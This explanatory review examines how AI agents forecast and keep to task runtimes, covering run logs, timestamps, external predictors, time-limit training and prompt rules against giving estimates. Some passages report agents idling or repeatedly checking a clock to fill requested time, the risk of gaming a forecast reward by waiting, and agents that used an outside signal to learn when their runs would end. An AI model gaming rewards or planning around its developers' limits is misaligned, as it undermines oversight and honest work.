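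A model's optimism may extend to code it didn't write. In a small comparison by Kaddour and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro gave GPT-5.2-Codex's solutions an average 91% chance of being correct and its own 72%. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own solutions 74% and Gemini's 51%. Both models overrated both sets. Much of the overconfidence after a run could therefore come from a tendency to rate plausible code as correct, whichever model wrote it, and outdated ideas about AI would explain little of that tendency.

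A model might also expect to succeed but overestimate the time it needs because it relies on records of how long people took. Those records mostly cover jobs that somebody finished, so the model would tend to expect to succeed and to need about as long as a person. No experiment has tested this, but it would account for both errors without any influence from text about older AI.

Researchers could test whether a model judges its general ability differently from its chances on particular tasks. They could ask it what share of 100 tasks it will solve, then ask in separate sessions for its chance of solving each one. The expected share is the average of the 100 individual chances, so a consistent model would give about the same number both ways. If it answered 40% for the whole set but averaged 75% on the individual tasks, it would be more optimistic about individual tasks than about its general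 ability. Repeating the first question about "an AI agent from 2024" would help show whether the model based the lower figure on older systems.

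## Ways to get better time estimates

Before a run, a model has no information about how long its runs usually take or how fast the provider will serve it. During the run, it has no measure of elapsed time unless something in the session records it. Most proposed remedies supply one of these facts. Others train the model to keep to a time limit or stop it from giving estimates at all.

### A log of past runs

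The most direct remedy is to record how long an agent's runs take and look up similar ones before forecasting. Planners use this method, called reference-class forecasting, when they estimate how long a building project will take from the recorded times of comparable projects instead of from a list of steps. It should suit models well, because past runtimes include the effects of the model's speed, its wrong turns and when it tends to stop, all of which a plan of the task leaves out.

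Suppose an agent has fixed five similar bugs in 6, 8, 9, 14 and 40 minutes. The median is 9 minutes, so a sensible forecast for the next one is "about 9 minutes, but possibly 40 or more". The 40-minute run raises the mean to 15.4 minutes, which is longer than any of the other four runs.

Five runs can't support a more exact figure. If the next run comes from the same mix as these five, each of the six is equally likely to be the longest, so there is a one in six chance that the next run will take more than 40 minutes. The chance that it will fall between the shortest and the longest of *n* past runs is

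$$\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

With five runs, this is 67%. A range that should contain the next run 90% of the time takes 19 runs.

The forecast should also change during the run. After 10 minutes, the three shortest runs no longer help. The other two lasted 14 and 40 minutes, so the agent might need another 4 minutes or another 30. After 15 minutes, only the 40-minute run is still useful, and it suggests 25 more minutes. A run that is already slow can therefore have more time left than the original forecast for the whole run.

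To find comparable runs, the harness has to record the kind of task, the model, the reasoning effort and whether the run succeeded. It should record time spent waiting for the user separately, because otherwise a run with 9 minutes of work and a 20-minute wait for permission would be logged as 29 minutes.

The log goes stale when the model, its speed setting or the harness changes, which happens often. Claude Code's changelog (Anthropic, 2026) lists Fable 5.2 as the new default Fable model on November 9, 2026. The next day's entry adds a fast mode on Vertex, Google's cloud platform, that falls back to standard speed if Vertex rejects it. Two runs with the same setting could therefore have different speeds, so the log should record the speed each run actually used. By June 22, 2026, Piebald (2026) had tracked Claude Code's prompts across 216 versions in an unofficial collection. Few of those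 updates can have changed runtimes much, and a harness that cleared its log after each one would never collect 19 comparable runs. It would do better to keep the old runs until several new runtimes fall outside the old range.

When only the writing speed changes, the harness can correct the old entries if it logged writing time separately. Suppose the 9-minute run was 6 minutes of writing at 80 tokens a second and 3 minutes of tools and delays. At 200 tokens a second, the writing would take 2.4 minutes and the whole run 5.4. A new model is harder to correct for, because it may also do a different amount of work.

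We don't know how much a log would improve forecasts. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave agents more information about the task, which didn't consistently help, but they never gave them records of their own past runs. The closest evidence is from Anthropic's test with JIRA tickets, where showing Claude ten tasks with recorded times barely changed the accuracy of its estimates of human working time. It may therefore be safer for the model only to pick out similar past runs, since models seem fairly good at distinguishing kinds of task, and for the harness to calculate the median and range.

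### Clocks and timestamps

Agents in AgentTime that had a tool for checking elapsed time could estimate almost exactly how long a task had taken once it was done. But elapsed time doesn't show how much work is left, and a model may see the time without acting on it.

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models use timestamps to decide when old information needs checking again. In its dataset, TicToc, an agent has already looked something up and the user then asks another question. The agent should look up a share price again after three hours, but it can reuse the radius of the Earth.

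TicToc has 1,864 conversations across 76 scenarios, each in three versions with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. At least five people judged whether the agent should look again in each version, and the researchers kept the 3,016 versions with a clear preference. A model's score is the average of how often it looked again when people wanted it to and how often it answered directly when they didn't. Guessing or always looking again scores 50%.

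Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored more than 65%. Most models looked things up more often after seeing timestamps, including when people thought it unnecessary, so they became more cautious but not much better at judging when a lookup was needed. Telling the models how much time had passed, so that they didn't have to calculate it, hardly helped either.

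One explanation is that the Qwen3 models mostly didn't factor in the time, since fewer than 4% of their reasoning texts contained a timestamp. Models also looked things up more often in longer conversations, whether or not they could see timestamps. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models may use the number of turns to estimate how old the information is.

Reminding models to be aware of the elapsed time had little to no effect. A longer prompt with example rules substantially helped advanced reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, but did little for most others. Training worked much better. Cheng and colleagues trained models on about 65% of the data using direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to give the preferred of two responses. All of these models then improved greatly on scenarios left out of training. They were open models with at most 8 billion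 parameters, and they learned when to repeat a lookup rather than how long tasks take.

Showing models the time had a larger effect in a study of deadlines. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a model negotiate a job offer within 4, 5 or 6 minutes. Each message used up the time the model took to write it, plus the time needed to say it at 150 words a minute, roughly the speed of speech. A 4-minute limit therefore left room for fewer than 600 words.

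In timed negotiations, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed 12 of 300 deals when the agents learned the time limit only at the start, and 97 when every message showed the remaining seconds. It closed at least 98% of deals when the limit was a number of messages instead of minutes, so it was able to negotiate. A repeated note that the deadline was approaching, with no number in it, produced even more deals than the countdown, so the model may not have needed the exact time.

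Sehgal and colleagues later told agents to work out the elapsed and remaining time themselves before each move. The agents knew the 150-word rule, so they could calculate much of the elapsed time from the length of the conversation.

| Deals closed | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit stated once | 1.7% | 43.3% | 16.3% |
| Told to track the time | 35.7% | 55.7% | 14.3% |
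| Shown the remaining time | 23.7% | 70.3% | 35.3% |

This comes close to testing whether telling a model its own speed helps, and the benefit depended heavily on the model. Without the simulated speaking time, tracking cut GPT-5-mini's deal rate at the 4-minute limit from 98% to 21%. The task was negotiation rather than forecasting, but the results are a reason to test a line such as "you write 80 tokens a second" on each model before relying on it.

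### Predictors outside the model

A separate program can make the forecast and revise it while the agent works. Ouyang and colleagues trained one on records of earlier runs to predict token use. During one software repair, its forecast rose when a check failed and fell again after a workaround passed.

The program's single-number predictions before a run were only slightly better than the agent's own, but its ranges were much better. At the start of a task, its ranges meant to contain the actual total 90% of the time did so 82.0% of the time, compared with 52.7% for the models' own ranges. The program's ranges were also about twice as wide, which accounts for part of the improvement. Even so, on a standard measure that penalizes both wide ranges and misses, the program's penalty was less than half that of the models.

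Ouyang and colleagues then used the forecasts to decide when to stop a run. They replayed 288 recorded GPT-5.4 runs on SWE-bench Verified under seven token budgets. Using the forecasts took an average of 21.3% fewer tokens than a fixed limit, and just as many runs finished. To get an estimate in minutes, a user would still have to convert the tokens using the model's current writing speed and add the time for tools.

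*AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) predicts time directly. The system is designed to reduce the carbon emissions of agents' work, and it must reserve enough time to finish each task before a deadline. A small language model with 4 billion parameters reads the request, divides the task into phases, gives each phase a cautious duration and adds them up. While the agent works, the small model compares the plan with the phases, tool calls and tokens so far to estimate what fraction *f* of the work is done.

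The simplest way to turn such a fraction into a time is

$$\text{remaining time} = \text{elapsed time} \times \frac{1-f}{f}$$

If 40% of the work took 6 minutes, the rest should take 9. This calculation doesn't require the model's speed, because the elapsed time already reflects it. The weak point is the estimate of *f*, the fraction of work done. If the predictor put *f* at 80% instead of 40%, it would forecast 1.5 minutes instead of 9. Agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work, so a predictor shouldn't rely only on the agent's estimate of its progress.

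Adding up cautious estimates gives a total that is far more cautious than the individual estimates. Suppose each of five phases takes 2 minutes 85% of the time and 6 minutes otherwise. Allowing 6 minutes for each phase gives 30 minutes in total. But if slow phases happen independently, the average total is 13 minutes, and 18 minutes is enough 97% of the time. A large allowance makes sense when missing the deadline would have serious consequences, but it overestimates how long the task is likely to take.

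### Training with time limits

Training can change what a model does with a clock. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, first trained Qwen3-8B on example solutions written under time limits, many of them with a timer tool. They then had it practise with limits of its own. A response that ran over the limit earned nothing, and one that finished in time earned a small fixed reward. A correct answer within the limit earned more, including a bonus proportional to

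$$\sin\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{t}{T}\right)$$

where *t* is the time used and *T* is the limit. An answer that uses half the time gets 71% of the bonus, and one that uses 90% of it gets almost all. During practice, the researchers also scaled the writing time that they reported to the model, to imitate faster and slower hardware. The model therefore couldn't succeed by learning one fixed speed, and had to go by the times it was shown.

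In the test, the time limit for each problem was three quarters of the time an unhurried attempt took. The table shows the share of problems finished in time on two maths benchmarks, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions.

| Finished in time | AIME | GPQA Diamond | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30.0% | 36.0% | 48.0% |
| After the example solutions | 46.7% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
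| After further practice without time limits | 33.3% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
| After further practice with time limits | 53.3% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

Most of the gain came from the example solutions. Practice with time limits added little, and its largest gain, on AIME, was two problems if the set contains 30, as the percentages suggest. Practice without time limits erased most of the gain on AIME and all of it on MATH, so ordinary training on correct answers may undo a model's timekeeping.

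The same test shows again that a timer isn't enough by itself. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model without this training, used the timer on every AIME problem but finished only a third of them in time.

Ma and colleagues train a model to fit its work to a time limit while using a timer. They didn't test whether the model could forecast how long a task would take, and there is little reason to expect their method to improve forecasts. Before a run, the model has neither a limit nor a timer, and because speeds varied during training, it had no stable runtime to learn.

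AgentTime's main experiment measured how closely agents keep to a requested time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent to work on a task "for a full" number of minutes or hours, and they tested three durations per task. The requests ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. A run counted as on time if it ended within 5% of the requested time.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
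| On time | 63% | 39% | 4% |
| Early | 3% | 13% | 55% |
| Late | 34% | 48% | 41% |
| Typical miss from the requested time | 1.18 times | 1.77 times | 2.86 times |
| Typical miss of its own forecasts | 2.9 times | 3.8 times | 2.6 times |

Fable 5.1 was the worst of the three at keeping to a requested time and the best at forecasting. It ran over on 79% of the shortest requests, with a median of 1.8 times the requested time, and stopped early on 89% of the longest, with a median of 0.3 times the requested time. Most of Astra's misses were small overruns on short requests. The two skills differ because an agent given 20 minutes can check a clock and adjust how much work it does, while a forecaster has to know in advance how much work there will be.

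With an agent like Astra, a user can sometimes set the duration instead of asking for a forecast. The drawback is that the agent may fill time it doesn't need. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of 49 on-time Astra runs on tasks with tools. In 11 of them, the agent was still changing its result or running a necessary job near the end. In 24 it was rechecking earlier work, which may or may not have been useful, and in 14 it had apparently finished and then slept. Similarly, on one science question, Fable 5.1 had an answer about 20 seconds into a 75-second request, then kept calling the clock until the time was up.

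The wording may have encouraged this, since an agent asked to work for a full 20 minutes would disobey by finishing in 8. Asking it to stop when it is done, and after 20 minutes at the latest, should avoid the waiting. But then the user knows only that it shouldn't take more than 20 minutes, not when it will finish. Cutting a run short can also lower the quality of the work. On one OSWorld task, Fable 5.1 scored 36% when asked for 15 minutes of work and 100% when asked for 60.

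A developer could instead train the model to forecast runtimes by rewarding forecasts close to the actual runtime. The forecast and the run would have to be in separate sessions, as they are in AgentTime. Otherwise, a model that forecast 20 minutes and finished in 8 could earn the reward by waiting another 12 minutes.

Better timekeeping also carries a risk, because it could help an agent plan around the limits its developers set. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko point to a public investigation of agents that used an outside signal to find out when their runs would end. Those agents are believed to come from OpenAI's internal runs.

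### Declining to estimate

An agent can avoid bad estimates by not giving any. Anthropic seems to have taken this approach with Claude Code, at least for a time, but it doesn't publish the prompt, so the evidence comes from unofficial copies.

The "Planning without timelines" section of *Claude Code System Prompt*, a copy dated December 9, 2025, instructs the model to give concrete steps without time estimates, never suggest timelines such as "this will take 2-3 weeks", and leave scheduling to users. An undated copy, *Doing Tasks*, has a shorter and broader instruction: "Avoid giving time estimates or predictions for how long tasks will take."

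It is unconfirmed whether Claude Code's prompt still contains the instruction against time estimates. Anthropic has since cut the prompt by more than 80% for its newer models, and it posted about the change on July 24, 2026, according to *Anthropic’s 80% Prompt Cut Shows AI Creating Its Own Technical Debt* (Ashley, 2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* reports that the company now tries to steer these models through context instead of hard rules. The cut might have removed a flat ban on time estimates, but that is a guess. Fable 5.1 gave a forecast for nearly every AgentTime task while running in Claude Code, so its prompt evidently didn't stop it from answering a direct question.

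The instruction makes the most sense for project plans. A user who reads that a feature will take three weeks may drop it or hire someone, when the agent could have built it that afternoon. A plan without dates is just as useful for doing the work, and it has no estimates that could be based on a person's speed instead of the agent's.

Users lose more when the agent won't estimate its own runtime. They have to decide whether to wait or do something else, and whether to start a job before a meeting. They also need a rough idea of how long a job normally takes to notice when an agent is stuck. Even an inaccurate forecast helps with both. A 15-minute forecast from Fable 5.1 is too unreliable for a schedule, but the user can infer from it that the job probably won't take all day. Current agents can usually tell long jobs from short ones, and a ban on estimates would remove that useful information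 as well as the bad numbers.

A narrower rule would keep more of the benefit. The agent could leave dates out of its plans but give a range based on logged runs when a user asks about runtime. With the five bug fixes in its log, it could answer that similar jobs usually took about 9 minutes and once took 40. If it had no comparable runs, it could say so and offer a rough guess, clearly labeled as its own time and not a person's.
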